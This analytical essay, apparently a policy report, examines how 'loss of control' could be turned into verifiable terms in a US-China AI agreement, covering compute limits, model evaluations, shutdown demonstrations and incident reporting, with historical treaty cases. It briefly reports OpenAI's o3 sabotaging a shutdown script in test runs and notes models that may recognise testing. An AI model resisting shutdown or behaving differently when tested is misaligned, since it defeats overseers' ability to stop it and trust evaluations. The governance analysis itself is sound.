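The talks were also slow partly because governments gave the experts only ten days of formal meetings a year from 2024 to 2026. Over those 30 days, the experts turned a disputed phrase into limits on time, area and targets. Delegates who disagree about what control means can still agree that a drone should stop after two hours, much as judges, in Sunstein's account, can agree on a result without sharing a theory. But the last week showed that a few governments can easily remove such details when every sentence needs consensus.

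The vague term probably caused some delay in another way, because each new version gave the majority a reason to wait for the next one, and officials could present it as progress. Nakamitsu and Thöni both called the November result a "significant achievement". If the majority had faced a plain refusal years earlier, it might have left the CCW and written its own treaty, as governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. It could then have defined meaningful human control as strictly as it liked. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mines treaty, and they would probably have stayed out of this one too.

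## How triggers and verification force a definition

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, and the two looked the same from the outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted. An inspector using it did not need to know what either government considered a dangerous missile.

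### What a checkable commitment needs

A commitment that another government can verify has five parts: an object, an observable sign, a threshold, somebody entitled to judge the evidence, and a consequence for a party that breaks the rule. In the missile treaty, the object was a type of missile, the sign was a pattern of neutrons, and the threshold was zero SS-20s.

Governments have found the last two parts especially hard to agree on. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares how several security agreements handle them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report to a board of 35 countries, which can refer a violation to the UN Security Council for sanctions. Under the New START nuclear treaty, American and Russian officials settled questions in a joint commission that decided by consensus. In January 2023 the United States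 complained that Russia had not met in that commission since October 2021, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty the following month.

The IAEA's method would not work well for an AI agreement between the United States and China, because both countries can veto Security Council resolutions. A joint commission would let either side block a finding against itself. Realistically, the response to a violation would therefore be left to the other side, which could, for example, publish the evidence or abandon its own promise.

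Some commitments have almost none of the five parts. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding on military AI that Bessent described in November 2026. But a written clause can be nearly as hard to check. A hypothetical treaty clause might read "each party shall prevent loss of control". Experts define its object, loss of control, in different ways, and the clause gives no sign, threshold, judge or consequence.

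A promise to "prevent" loss of control raises another difficulty, because a party breaks it only once control has been lost, which may be too late. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use "loss of control" for AI that disempowers humanity, which they think would probably lead to extinction. If the parties adopted this reading, nobody could usefully report a breach. The parties would have to choose an earlier warning sign, and that choice would largely determine what "loss of control" meant in practice.

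### A limit on training compute

The parties could ban any training run above a set number of computing operations. An inspector would look for AI chips and the electricity and cooling they need. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into keeping monitored data centres within the limit, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect new chips to be fairly easy to track, because one company makes almost all advanced AI processors, three make the memory, and one makes the most advanced manufacturing machines.

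Hidden chips are harder to find, especially in small facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten measure size in equivalents of the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use rooftop coolers like a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. A program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. A government that actively hid a site might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

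The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed put the absolute limit between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a thousand chips would reach 10²⁴ in a month, in a building that satellites would probably miss. Reaching 10²⁷ within a year would take about 80,000 chips, which are much harder to hide. A limit low enough to catch most dangerous models may therefore be too low to enforce, so the parties have to consider enforcement as well as danger when they choose a number.

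This test reflects the reading that only the most capable systems can escape human control, and it uses training compute as a rough measure of capability. It misses a smaller model that escapes because its operators were careless. It also misses improvements in algorithms, which let developers get more from the same compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) therefore lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with limits on AI research itself, including whistleblowers and reviews of training code, but acknowledges that some are not ready to use.

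The country with the best models would object to a limit just above its latest model, because its rival could then catch up. The rival would object to a lower limit that let the leading country keep its existing models.

### An evaluation of dangerous capabilities

Instead of limiting compute, the parties could promise not to deploy any model until tests had shown that it did not copy itself or resist being switched off. An inspector who saw the test scores would also need to know which model had produced them, because a company could submit a harmless model for the test and run a different one. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that public documents and ordinary access were generally not enough to verify that a provider was serving the model it had evaluated.

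Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, set out what it would take to close this gap. A "Prover", such as a company or government, declares how it has used its large collections of AI chips. A "Verifier" then has to establish four things:

- the Prover trained and ran its models as declared;
- those models have the properties that the rules require;
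- the known data centres did no other large-scale work;
- there are no large hidden data centres.

An evaluation covers only the models' properties. To verify other facts, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think whistleblower programmes could start fairly soon, but expect that a determined state could get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

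The parties would still need a pass mark. In 2025 Palisade Research tested whether AI models would let a computer shut them down. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 of 100 when its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. If a treaty allowed up to ten failures in 100, o3 would pass with that instruction and fail without it. A government that wanted strict rules would leave the instruction out, on the grounds that an AI system should allow a shutdown without being told to.

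An evaluation treats loss of control as something a model is able or inclined to do, even if it has never done it. It misses cases where people gradually hand over decisions to a model that behaves perfectly, and it may miss a model that recognises when somebody is testing it. A government with secret military models would object to running a rival's tests on them. The testers may also have secrets to protect, because questions about weapons can reveal what their writers know.

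### A demonstrated shutdown

The parties could also require each other to show that they can switch off their systems. An inspector might watch the power meters at a data centre, time the shutdown, and return later to check that the chips were still off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable as a last resort if all the chips are in monitored facilities, because an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one place.

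Barnett and Scher use the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work internationally. Such a switch is of little use unless someone has the authority to use it. Inspectors could also check parts of this, for instance by asking which official can order a private company to shut down a system, under which law, and who can be reached at night.

Under this test's definition, control is lost when nobody can stop the system. The test would have missed the failure in the Hugging Face break-in, where the difficulty was noticing the agents rather than stopping them. A demonstration at one building also doesn't show whether copies elsewhere can be stopped. And a government might have a working switch but never dare to use it because its hospitals and banks depend on the system.

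A country whose developers publish their models, such as China, would have the most reason to object, since a developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Military officials in either country might object too, because an enemy who learns how to shut down a data centre quickly also learns how to attack it.

### A duty to report incidents

A reporting duty would require the parties to tell each other after something had gone wrong. American officials have described the trigger in at least two ways. The United States proposed a system in September for incidents that "could threaten national security", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). In November, Bessent spoke of serious incidents, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. If an AI agent closed one hospital for a day, the incident would be serious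 but would not obviously threaten national security. An agent that read a defence contractor's files might threaten national security without causing any immediate harm.

An inspector could see the reports, any logs that came with them, and traces of the incident on the receiving country's own computers. If the other side never noticed an incident, or hid it, the inspector would probably have nothing to see. Baker and colleagues suggest that if a host government should have detected a violation on its territory but didn't report it, that failure could be evidence that the government was involved. This works only if everyone already agrees on what the government should have reported.

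A reporting duty usually requires a broad definition of "loss of control", under which even an hour-long loss counts. Such a duty misses dangers that have not yet caused an incident, and a surrender of control so gradual that nobody would record it as an incident. The side that expects more incidents, or has more trouble keeping them secret, would object.

### Four events under the four rules

Suppose the parties adopted all four tests, which limit training to 10²⁶ operations, allow ten failures in 100 test runs, require developers to be able to stop every copy of a model within 15 minutes, and require a report within three days of discovering that an agent has entered foreign computers without permission. The table applies these rules to four invented events. Every model except the one in the first row is below the compute limit.

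| Event | Compute limit | Evaluation | Shutdown | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory trains a model with 10²⁷ operations, and it behaves well in every test | Broken | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| An agent that passed its tests closes a foreign hospital; its developer discovers this a week later, stops it in ten minutes and reports it the next day | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| A company publishes a model that passed its tests, and a stranger retrains it to spread by itself | Kept | Kept, unless the rule covers altered copies | Broken | Broken only if the copies enter foreign computers and the company knows but stays silent |
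| A country's power grid comes to depend on an AI system that nobody dares switch off | Kept | Kept | Kept on paper | Kept |

Many people would say the developer lost control of the agent that closed the hospital, but the event breaks none of the four rules. The well-behaved model breaks one, even though nobody has lost control of anything. The parties have replaced a phrase they understood differently with rules they both understand the same way, but these rules don't cover some of what each party originally feared.

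Baker and colleagues see this as a general problem. They explain how to check whether a model stayed below a set number of operations or a set test score, but say others must work out whether such rules achieve their purpose. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise do not address who would run the inspections, what would trigger a response, or how the parties would resolve a dispute. Verification researchers have made the most progress on observable signs and have left much of the definition to diplomats.

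### How better monitoring can create disputes

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a technical expert. Each reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

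Daley applies this history to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a threshold and let a joint secretariat monitor it. The agreement has all five parts of a checkable commitment, including consequences settled in advance. But to check that a run stayed below its declared size, a monitor might ask for lists of chips, records of network traffic and details of the work. These could show how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and which data centres support its military. Even regular summaries might reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments.

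The inspected government then has a reason to release less information. This leaves more doubt about whether it is complying, which politicians on the other side can use to demand more access. Those demands make the inspected government more afraid of spying. Daley argues that AI speeds up this cycle, because the software that finds a forbidden training run in the data can also find secrets there. A government also has to consider what a future system might infer from records it hands over today.

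Some technical methods could reduce the exposure. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a Verifier that records all traffic entering and leaving a data centre as hashes, short codes from which nobody can practically recover the contents. The Prover must later show that its declared work matches the hashes. Baker and colleagues suggest running compliance tests inside secure hardware that releases only a yes or no.

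A yes or no answer is useful only when it is clear. Suppose a data centre has used 8 per cent more electricity than its declared work can explain, and the operator blames a faulty cooling system. Baker and colleagues recommend that the Verifier first ask for clarification, then investigate the site and, if doubts remain, request more intrusive methods, which might include reading the Prover's code. In extreme cases, the Verifier could demand that the Prover turn off some or all of its chips during the investigation. Within a few weeks, the dispute over electricity use could turn into one about spying.

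Governments have sometimes refused verification for this reason. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a method for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. They also describe how rivals accepted intrusive inspections under START I, a 1991 nuclear treaty. Inspectors were present day and night at certain facilities and examined vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Daley's cycle is therefore not inevitable. But a missile plant has a narrow purpose, while one AI data centre may serve shoppers, scientists and intelligence agencies at the same time, so a monitor would find it harder to look only at what the treaty covers.

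Daley wants governments to test monitoring systems jointly before they negotiate, to learn what the systems detect and what information they leak. This might at least stop negotiators from inventing technical objections at the last minute. He accepts that tests cannot show how much doubt is tolerable. If a treaty gave an exact figure for training compute but left that question open, it could still break down over whether the parties had verified compliance adequately.

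### How long a vague trigger can last

The parties may prefer to avoid all this and promise only to report a "serious loss of control", without defining it. The wording causes no dispute until an incident satisfies one side's reading and not the other's. Let λ be the number of incidents a year, f the share that fall between the two readings, and T a number of years. The expected number of disputed incidents is λfT. If incidents are independent and occur at a steady average rate, the chance of no dispute in that time is

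P = exp(−λfT).

This table uses invented numbers for a five-year period in which one incident in 20 falls between the readings (f = 0.05).

| Incidents a year | Disputed incidents expected in five years | Chance of no dispute in five years | Average wait for the first dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 61% | 10 years |
| 5 | 1.25 | 29% | 4 years |
| 20 | 5 | 0.7% | 1 year |

A vague trigger can thus work for years while AI agents are rare, then fail soon after they become common. Suppose there are 2 incidents in the first year and the number doubles annually, reaching 32 in the fifth year and 62 in total. The chance of no dispute over the five years falls to about 4.5 per cent. In the model of the decision to sign, q, the chance that the parties must settle the term, would then be about 95 per cent.

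The parties can offset a rise in incidents by bringing their readings closer together. With 20 incidents a year, they could restore the 61 per cent chance by cutting f from 0.05 to 0.005. They would need to agree on nine out of ten of the disputed cases, but not on a full definition. For example, they might agree that any incident that closes a hospital counts and leave minor intrusions for later.

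A vague trigger goes undisputed for longer when incidents stay hidden. If the other side learns of only one incident in ten, 20 incidents a year cause no more disputes than 2 would if it learned of them all. Better monitoring would bring the first dispute sooner. If it revealed half of the 20, the chance of five years without a dispute would fall from 61 per cent to about 8 per cent. The parties would dispute more because they knew of more incidents, but an observer who judged the agreement by the number of disputes might wrongly conclude that monitoring had damaged it.

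Tacit restraint has a similar effect. A government that notices a doubtful incident may say nothing, perhaps because one of its own laboratories had a similar accident a month earlier. But restraint can end suddenly. After a quarrel over tariffs, the same government could publish two years of complaints it had held back, and nobody could have predicted this from the formula.

Incidents may not be independent either. If one faulty model broke into ten companies in a week, the governments would probably have a single argument about it. For the same average number of incidents, this clustering makes a quiet period more likely than the formula suggests. A dispute can also change f, because a government that has publicly committed to a narrow reading may find it embarrassing to accept a broader one next time.

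### Whether the more law-abiding side is worse off

Critics of AI agreements often argue that the two sides would not feel equally bound. Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, say American courts and agencies would make companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They also believe China wants arms control because it is behind in AI and would gain if everyone else slowed down. In their view, the computing time, talent and electricity that matter in AI are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings".

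The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* reaches a similar conclusion from two historical cases. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of battleships. Japan withdrew in 1934, after the other navies had spent years planning around those limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 but secretly built a huge weapons programme. R Street blames both failures on weak verification and how little countries lost by defecting, and says AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage".

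The Soviet programme supports the argument much better than the naval treaty does. Countries could count battleships, and Japan announced its withdrawal, so better inspections would not have solved the problem. Chips are also fairly close to tonnage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares them with nuclear material because both are expensive, countable and dependent on a few suppliers, though it warns that governments took decades to build the nuclear inspection system. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want the United States to deny chips to China, which requires some ability to track them. They could reply that stopping chips at an American or allied factory is easier than inspecting a data centre in China, though they admit that smugglers already evade the existing controls.

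Both articles are about formal limits in general, but the objection also applies to vague limits. If the treaty said only "prevent loss of control", an American company's lawyers might read the phrase broadly to be safe, and the company might cancel a risky project. A Chinese laboratory could ask its government which reading applied and receive the most convenient answer, with no independent court to overrule it.

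R Street itself says that hotlines, regular talks and voluntary norms can be useful without limiting what either country builds, and it recommends that the United States go no further. The plans Bessent described in November are mostly of this kind, with the two countries exchanging testing methods and warning each other of incidents. Dodge and Hochberg's argument about obedience has little force against such measures because they set no limits to obey.

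The other reply is that vague wording gives the law-abiding side leeway too. Suppose a treaty banned training above 10²⁶ operations but provided no inspections. An American company would have to stop at that number, while a Chinese one might secretly continue. If the treaty instead required both only to prevent loss of control, the American company could train past that number and argue in court that its safeguards met the requirement. The objection is therefore strongest against a precise rule without verification.

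Vague reporting duties may still burden an open country more, because more of its incidents become public. Suppose the United States and China each have ten incidents a year, and outsiders learn of nine of the American ones, through journalists, lawsuits and state reporting laws, but only one of the Chinese ones. Nine out of ten disputes about the word "serious" would then concern American conduct, even if both governments had interpreted it honestly.

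## What earlier agreements with vague terms show

The United States and China have disagreed since the 1970s about what "acknowledge" means in their joint statements on Taiwan, and they have never had to settle it. The Security Council warned Iraq of "serious consequences", and just over four months later two of the governments that had voted for the warning went to war based on their own interpretation of it. The 1992 climate convention and the 2018 statement on North Korea's nuclear weapons also depended on disputed terms, but had different results.

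### "Acknowledge" and the status of Taiwan

In the Shanghai Communiqué of February 1972, the United States acknowledged that Chinese people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait maintain that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it. To acknowledge a claim can mean to note that somebody makes it, or to accept it. American governments say they only noted the claim, while China reads the American position as closer to acceptance. The Chinese negotiators knew the difference. Taipei Times (2024) quotes an American record in which China's premier, Zhou Enlai, distinguishes "acknowledge" from "recognize" and says lawyers might care about the distinction.

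The two countries established diplomatic relations in January 1979. The English text, in the American Institute in Taiwan's *Joint Communique* (1979), still used "acknowledges", but the Chinese verb changed from 认识到 (*rènshi dào*), "to be aware", in 1972 to 承认 (*chéngrèn*) in 1979. The new verb can mean "acknowledge" but is also the usual word for recognizing a government. In *A translation problem in the Joint Communique*, Oksenberg (1979), the White House's China specialist, warned that linguists would notice the stronger word. He proposed replying that both governments had worked from the English, that the United States had signed nothing, and that Britain also translated 承认 as "acknowledge".

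The American leaders do not seem to have intended this second ambiguity. According to State Department historians' notes on the memorandum, Stapleton Roy, a diplomat in Beijing, spotted the new word on 15 December 1978, just before the announcement. His office did not alert Washington, partly because Chinese officials had said the change made no difference and several dictionaries supported that claim. China may have chosen the stronger word on purpose, but the memorandum does not show this.

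Other parts of the 1979 arrangement were precise. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the United States would cut official ties with Taiwan, withdraw its forces before 1 April and end the 1954 defence treaty. The two countries would exchange ambassadors from 1 March. Officials could check these steps without knowing what "acknowledges" meant. Each government also published its own position on Taiwan's future. China's statement, in a document released by the CIA, called reunification "entirely China's internal affair", while the United States said it expected a peaceful settlement.

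No event has yet forced the two governments to choose one reading. The United States went on selling weapons to Taiwan, and China fired missiles into nearby waters in 1995 and 1996, but both kept to their positions. Lately China has pressed for clearer wording. American officials have usually said they "do not support" Taiwan's independence. In September 2026, Xi urged Trump to "oppose" it, as The Straits Times' *China's Xi presses Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in stark call* reports. Jennifer Welch, a former White House official quoted in the article, thought "opposing" would imply an active effort to contain people China considers pro-independence. Xi had asked President Biden for the same wording in November 2024, and China asked the Trump administration privately in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call*.

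The United States has kept its wording so far. Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reports that the White House left Taiwan out of its fact sheet on the September summit, although the Chinese readout included it. In November, Chinese state media reported that Trump said the United States "does not support" Taiwanese independence, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Says US Does Not Support Taiwan Independence*. If he had said "oppose", China would have gained a clearer statement without the two countries agreeing on what "acknowledge" had meant since 1972.

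### "Dangerous" interference with the climate

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 aims to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", where "anthropogenic" means caused by people. "Dangerous" is vague, because a rise in sea level that would flood an island state might be only an expense to a country with high ground and money for sea walls. The convention says that ecosystems should have time to adapt, food production should not be threatened, and economic development should be able to continue. A government could stress the first two conditions to argue for fast cuts in emissions, or the third to argue for slow ones.

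The parties could leave the word undefined for years because no particular cut in emissions depended on it. They met almost every year and shared a scientific review, the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In 2009 some leaders in Copenhagen recognized a scientific view that warming should stay below 2°C, though the full conference only took note of their text. The parties adopted that limit in Cancún in 2010. Island states wanted 1.5°C, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 included both numbers, with the goals of keeping warming "well below 2°C" and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

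A temperature limit does not determine how much each country must cut, because countries can divide the remaining emissions in different ways and still meet it. Suppose they agreed that the world could emit another 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. A rich country with 4 per cent of the world's people and 12 per cent of its current emissions would receive 20 billion tonnes if they divided the total by population, but 60 billion if they divided it by current emissions. If they also counted past emissions, it might receive nothing.

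The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had instead given richer countries binding targets without defining "dangerous", and the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own contribution. Even so, in the final hours of the Paris talks the American delegation objected to a sentence saying that developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets, and the organisers changed the word to "should".

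In an advisory opinion in July 2025, the International Court of Justice treated 1.5°C as the parties' primary goal and said that countries do not have unlimited freedom in choosing their contributions. The opinion is not binding and does not set a figure for any country. The parties have turned a vague word into a fairly clear collective limit, but they still argue about who must do what, and annual global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 50% higher than in 1992.

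### Resolution 1441 and the Iraq war

Byers sets out the rival arguments about whether Resolution 1441 allowed an attack on Iraq. The British argument began with a 1990 resolution in which the Council authorized force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. A 1991 resolution set the terms of a ceasefire, including disarmament, and on the British view it suspended the authority to use force without ending it. A serious violation of those terms, a "material breach", would revive that authority. In Resolution 1441 the Council found Iraq in material breach and gave it a final chance to comply, so Britain argued that no further Council decision was necessary if Iraq failed again.

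Those who disagreed argued that the 1991 resolution had ended the authority, and that individual states could not revive it because the ceasefire was between Iraq and the Council. They also argued that the Council had found a breach but attached no legal consequence to it. After the vote, representatives of every member, including the United States and Britain, said publicly that the new resolution provided no "automaticity" for the use of force. This seemed to reassure the war's opponents, but a lawyer defending the war could say that no "automaticity" ruled out only an attack before the Council met again.

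The governments also used different methods to interpret the text. Byers explains that the United States and Britain looked mainly at its purpose, which was to make Iraq obey, so they read gaps as allowing enforcement. Many other governments thought the Council had authorized only what it plainly said, because an invasion intrudes so severely on a state's sovereignty. Experts using these two methods could honestly reach opposite conclusions from the same words.

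The resolution gave Iraq 30 days to declare its weapons programmes. Its fourth paragraph said that false statements in the declaration "and" a failure to cooperate would be a further material breach, which could be read as requiring both. On 7 December 2002, the day Iraq delivered its declaration, the US Department of Justice's *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002) concluded that false statements or omissions alone would be enough. Brookings' *U.N.'s Iraq Vote Sets Stage for More Friction* had already predicted that Washington and London would treat a denial that Iraq had weapons as grounds for war, and that other members would disagree. In March 2003 the two governments invaded without a second resolution.

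Byers nevertheless defends the ambiguity. He argues that Bush was determined to remove Saddam Hussein and that the Council could not stop him. In 2002 Bush had claimed a right to attack threats that were still developing, a much wider right than the usual one of self-defence. If the United States had invaded on that basis alone and other states had accepted it, the law might have changed. The ambiguous resolution let the Americans and British rely on the Council's own decisions instead, while France and Russia kept their legal objections. Byers calls ambiguity "a legal safety valve" that buys time. His 2021 article finds five forms of it in resolutions on Iraq, Libya and Syria, and rejects the view that it is a "design weakness".

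This is a stronger defence of the rules on war than of the resolution as a way to preserve cooperation. It also depends on a comparison with events that never happened. Nobody knows whether the United States would have invaded on its wider theory or how other governments would have reacted. Byers himself thinks Tony Blair's support may have been decisive in persuading Americans, and that Britain needed a plausible legal argument to offer that support. If the Council had adopted nothing, or had clearly required a second decision, Britain might have stayed out, so the ambiguity that protected the law could also have made the invasion easier.

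Byers concedes some of the other objections. Like Kelman on the Oslo accord, he thinks ambiguity favours the stronger party. Inspectors never found evidence of an imminent threat from Iraq, so even people who accepted the British reading could doubt whether the facts justified using it. After the war, Council members worded two resolutions on Iraq very tightly so that nobody could claim they had retroactively approved the invasion. This suggests they had learned to distrust unclear wording, at least on that subject.

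### "Complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula"

President Trump and North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, met in Singapore on 12 June 2018. In their joint statement, North Korea committed to "work toward complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula", and Trump promised security guarantees. The American government took the phrase to mean that North Korea would give up its warheads, the material for making more, and the facilities that produced it. The day after the meeting, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo insisted that "complete" also covered verification, although the statement did not mention it.

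But the phrase refers to the whole peninsula, which includes South Korea. South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but the United States promises to defend it, with American nuclear weapons if necessary. In December 2018 North Korea's state news agency said in a commentary that denuclearization meant removing the American nuclear threat before North Korea gave up its own weapons. On that reading, the United States might have to withdraw forces or change its promise to South Korea first. The term was therefore ambiguous in the narrow sense, as well as vague about what counted as "complete".

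When the two leaders met again in Hanoi in February 2019, they had to decide what North Korea would give up and what it would get in return. North Korea offered to dismantle Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex. Its foreign minister said it wanted relief in return from the parts of five UN sanctions resolutions that hurt the civilian economy. Trump said that this amounted to lifting the sanctions entirely and that North Korea would have to give up other sites too. Reuters later reported that he had handed Kim a paper calling for North Korea to transfer its nuclear weapons and bomb fuel to the United States. The leaders left without an agreement. Talks between officials in Stockholm broke down that October, and in 2022 North Korea passed a law that Kim said made its nuclear status irreversible.

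The vague wording had some temporary value. North Korea tested no nuclear weapon or long-range missile between the two summits, though it had announced that pause before Singapore. A precise text would probably not have saved the talks. In a 1992 declaration on denuclearizing the peninsula, North and South Korea promised not to test, make, possess or deploy nuclear weapons, and not to have plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. North Korea broke that promise, even though it was much clearer than the one made in Singapore.

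### Water between Israel and Jordan

The peace treaty that Israel and Jordan signed in 1994 contains a vague phrase that has caused little trouble and a gap that caused a crisis within five years. Jordan wanted Israel to recognize its water "rights", while Israel preferred to agree on quantities. According to Fischhendler, Wolf and Eckstein, in *The Role of Creative Language in Addressing Political Asymmetries*, the negotiators settled on "rightful allocations", which sounded like rights but meant the amounts in the treaty. Some of Jordan's water would come from the Sea of Galilee, but Israel denied that Jordan had any claim to it. So the negotiators left the lake unnamed and described the source as the Jordan River just upstream of a set of gates.

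The Israel-Jordan peace treaty states the normal water allocations exactly. Israel may pump 12 million cubic metres from the Yarmouk River between mid-May and mid-October, and Jordan gets the rest of the flow (INCORE, *Israel-Jordan Peace Treaty*). *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution* (Fischhendler, 2008) found that some of the treaty's ambiguities were deliberate and let each government present it differently at home. Others left room to change the allocations in a crisis without a new treaty.

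That flexibility became a problem in March 1999, after the driest winter in years. Israel's water commissioner told his Jordanian counterpart that Israel would cut supplies by 40 per cent, and the Jordanian left after five minutes, according to JTA, a news agency. Israel was cutting water to its own farmers and expected Jordan to share the shortage, but Jordan insisted on the full amount. The treaty did not provide for a severe drought, and although it required the two countries to "cooperate in finding additional sources", it did not determine who would pay for them. Jordan's parliament rejected a motion to cancel the treaty, and the two governments put the dispute on hold while they talked.

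In *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive*, Fischhendler (2008) argues from this case that ambiguity becomes much harder to clarify when both politics and the water supply are unstable, because the parties no longer see the question as being only about water. He also finds that this difficulty rises unevenly. Once a disagreement passes a certain point, it can become a conflict very quickly, though there are early signs. The evidence is a single treaty between a stronger state and a weaker one, so it shows that such a jump can happen, but not how often.

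The pattern Fischhendler describes continued after the drought. Israel agreed in 2021 to sell Jordan additional water, and later tried to make renewal conditional on Jordanian officials moderating their public statements, according to a researcher quoted by Ynetnews. Jordan did not want to link the two.

### Firm and flexible wording in 107 countries

Famous cases cannot show what vague wording usually does, because negotiators tend to save it for the most difficult subjects. If states ignore a vague clause, the cause may be the wording or the difficulty of the task. Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, found an agreement in which the vagueness of a clause was largely unrelated to the difficulty of the task.

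In 1991, about 50 people from 35 countries met in Paris for three days to discuss national human rights institutions, the public bodies that monitor a government's respect for human rights. Few expected an agreement, but four participants, from Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines, wrote a set of principles behind the scenes. The meeting adopted them without debate on the last day, and the UN General Assembly endorsed them unchanged in 1993. Governments had almost no chance to weaken the parts they disliked, so whether a recommendation was firm or flexible depended largely on haste and on what the four drafters knew.

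Linos and Pegram recorded whether institutions in 107 countries had each of 22 safeguards when they were set up. The Paris Principles use firm language to recommend eight of these, including a basis in law and the power to advise on legislation. They use flexible language for nine others, including the power to compel evidence and protection against appointment by the executive. Linos and Pegram count vague, optional and conditional wording as flexible. The Principles do not mention the remaining five safeguards. Experts rated the firm and flexible recommendations as about equally hard to carry out, and before the Paris meeting institutions already had 63 per cent of the firmly recommended safeguards and 64 per cent of the flexibly recommended ones.

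Linos and Pegram found that countries that set up an institution after the meeting had a 74 per cent chance of adopting a safeguard if the Principles recommended it in firm language, and a 55 per cent chance if the Principles did not mention it. The gap was widest in authoritarian states, where the figures were 81 and 42 per cent. Safeguards recommended in flexible language were no more likely to be adopted than those the Principles left out. Linos and Pegram also compared institutions set up before and after the meeting.

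| Chance that an institution had a safeguard | Before Paris | After Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Firm language, democracies | 65% | 76% |
| Firm language, authoritarian states | 65% | 81% |
| Flexible language, democracies | 65% | 64% |
| Flexible language, authoritarian states | 64% | 44% |

The drop from 64 to 44 per cent suggests that flexible wording can do harm rather than simply have no effect. A government that wants credit for following an agreement but dislikes its purpose can do everything the firm clauses require and cut back on what the flexible ones cover. In their case studies, Linos and Pegram found politicians who cited the flexible clauses to justify leaving out safeguards that were common in their region. If an AI treaty required each country to name an emergency contact and take "appropriate" measures against loss of control, a government might name the contact, announce that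 it had complied, and do nothing else.

The before-and-after figures are weaker evidence than the rest, because they compare different countries and only 30 of the countries in the analysis were authoritarian. Safeguards that were not in the Principles also became rarer in authoritarian states, so the flexible wording may not have caused the decline. Much of the flexible wording also used "may" where the firm wording used "shall", which makes a safeguard optional rather than ambiguous.

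Linos and Pegram's study also cannot show whether constructive ambiguity gets rivals to agree, which is the main benefit diplomats claim for it. The Paris drafters did not choose flexible words to win over a reluctant government, and no state's security depended on another's human rights institution. The study measures only the effects of flexible clauses after adoption.

### What separated the outcomes

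The four diplomatic cases differ in how patient the parties could afford to be and in what they could do when patience ran out.

| | Taiwan communiqués | Climate convention | Resolution 1441 | Singapore statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed term | "acknowledges" | "dangerous" interference | "serious consequences", "consider" | "complete denuclearization" |
| Could both sides live with inaction? | Yes, so far | Large emitters could; island states much less | No, the United States wanted to act | Not for long, because North Korea wanted sanctions relief |
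| Was there an early deadline? | No | No | Yes, 30 days for Iraq's declaration | No fixed date, but a second summit within nine months |
| Could one side act on its own reading? | Yes, at the risk of war | Yes, each state controls its emissions | Yes, by invading | Yes, by keeping its weapons or its sanctions |
| Was there a procedure for settling the meaning? | No | Yes, regular conferences | Only the Council, where five members have a veto | No |
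| Result | Both readings survive | Agreed temperature goals, no agreed national shares | War on one reading | No deal |

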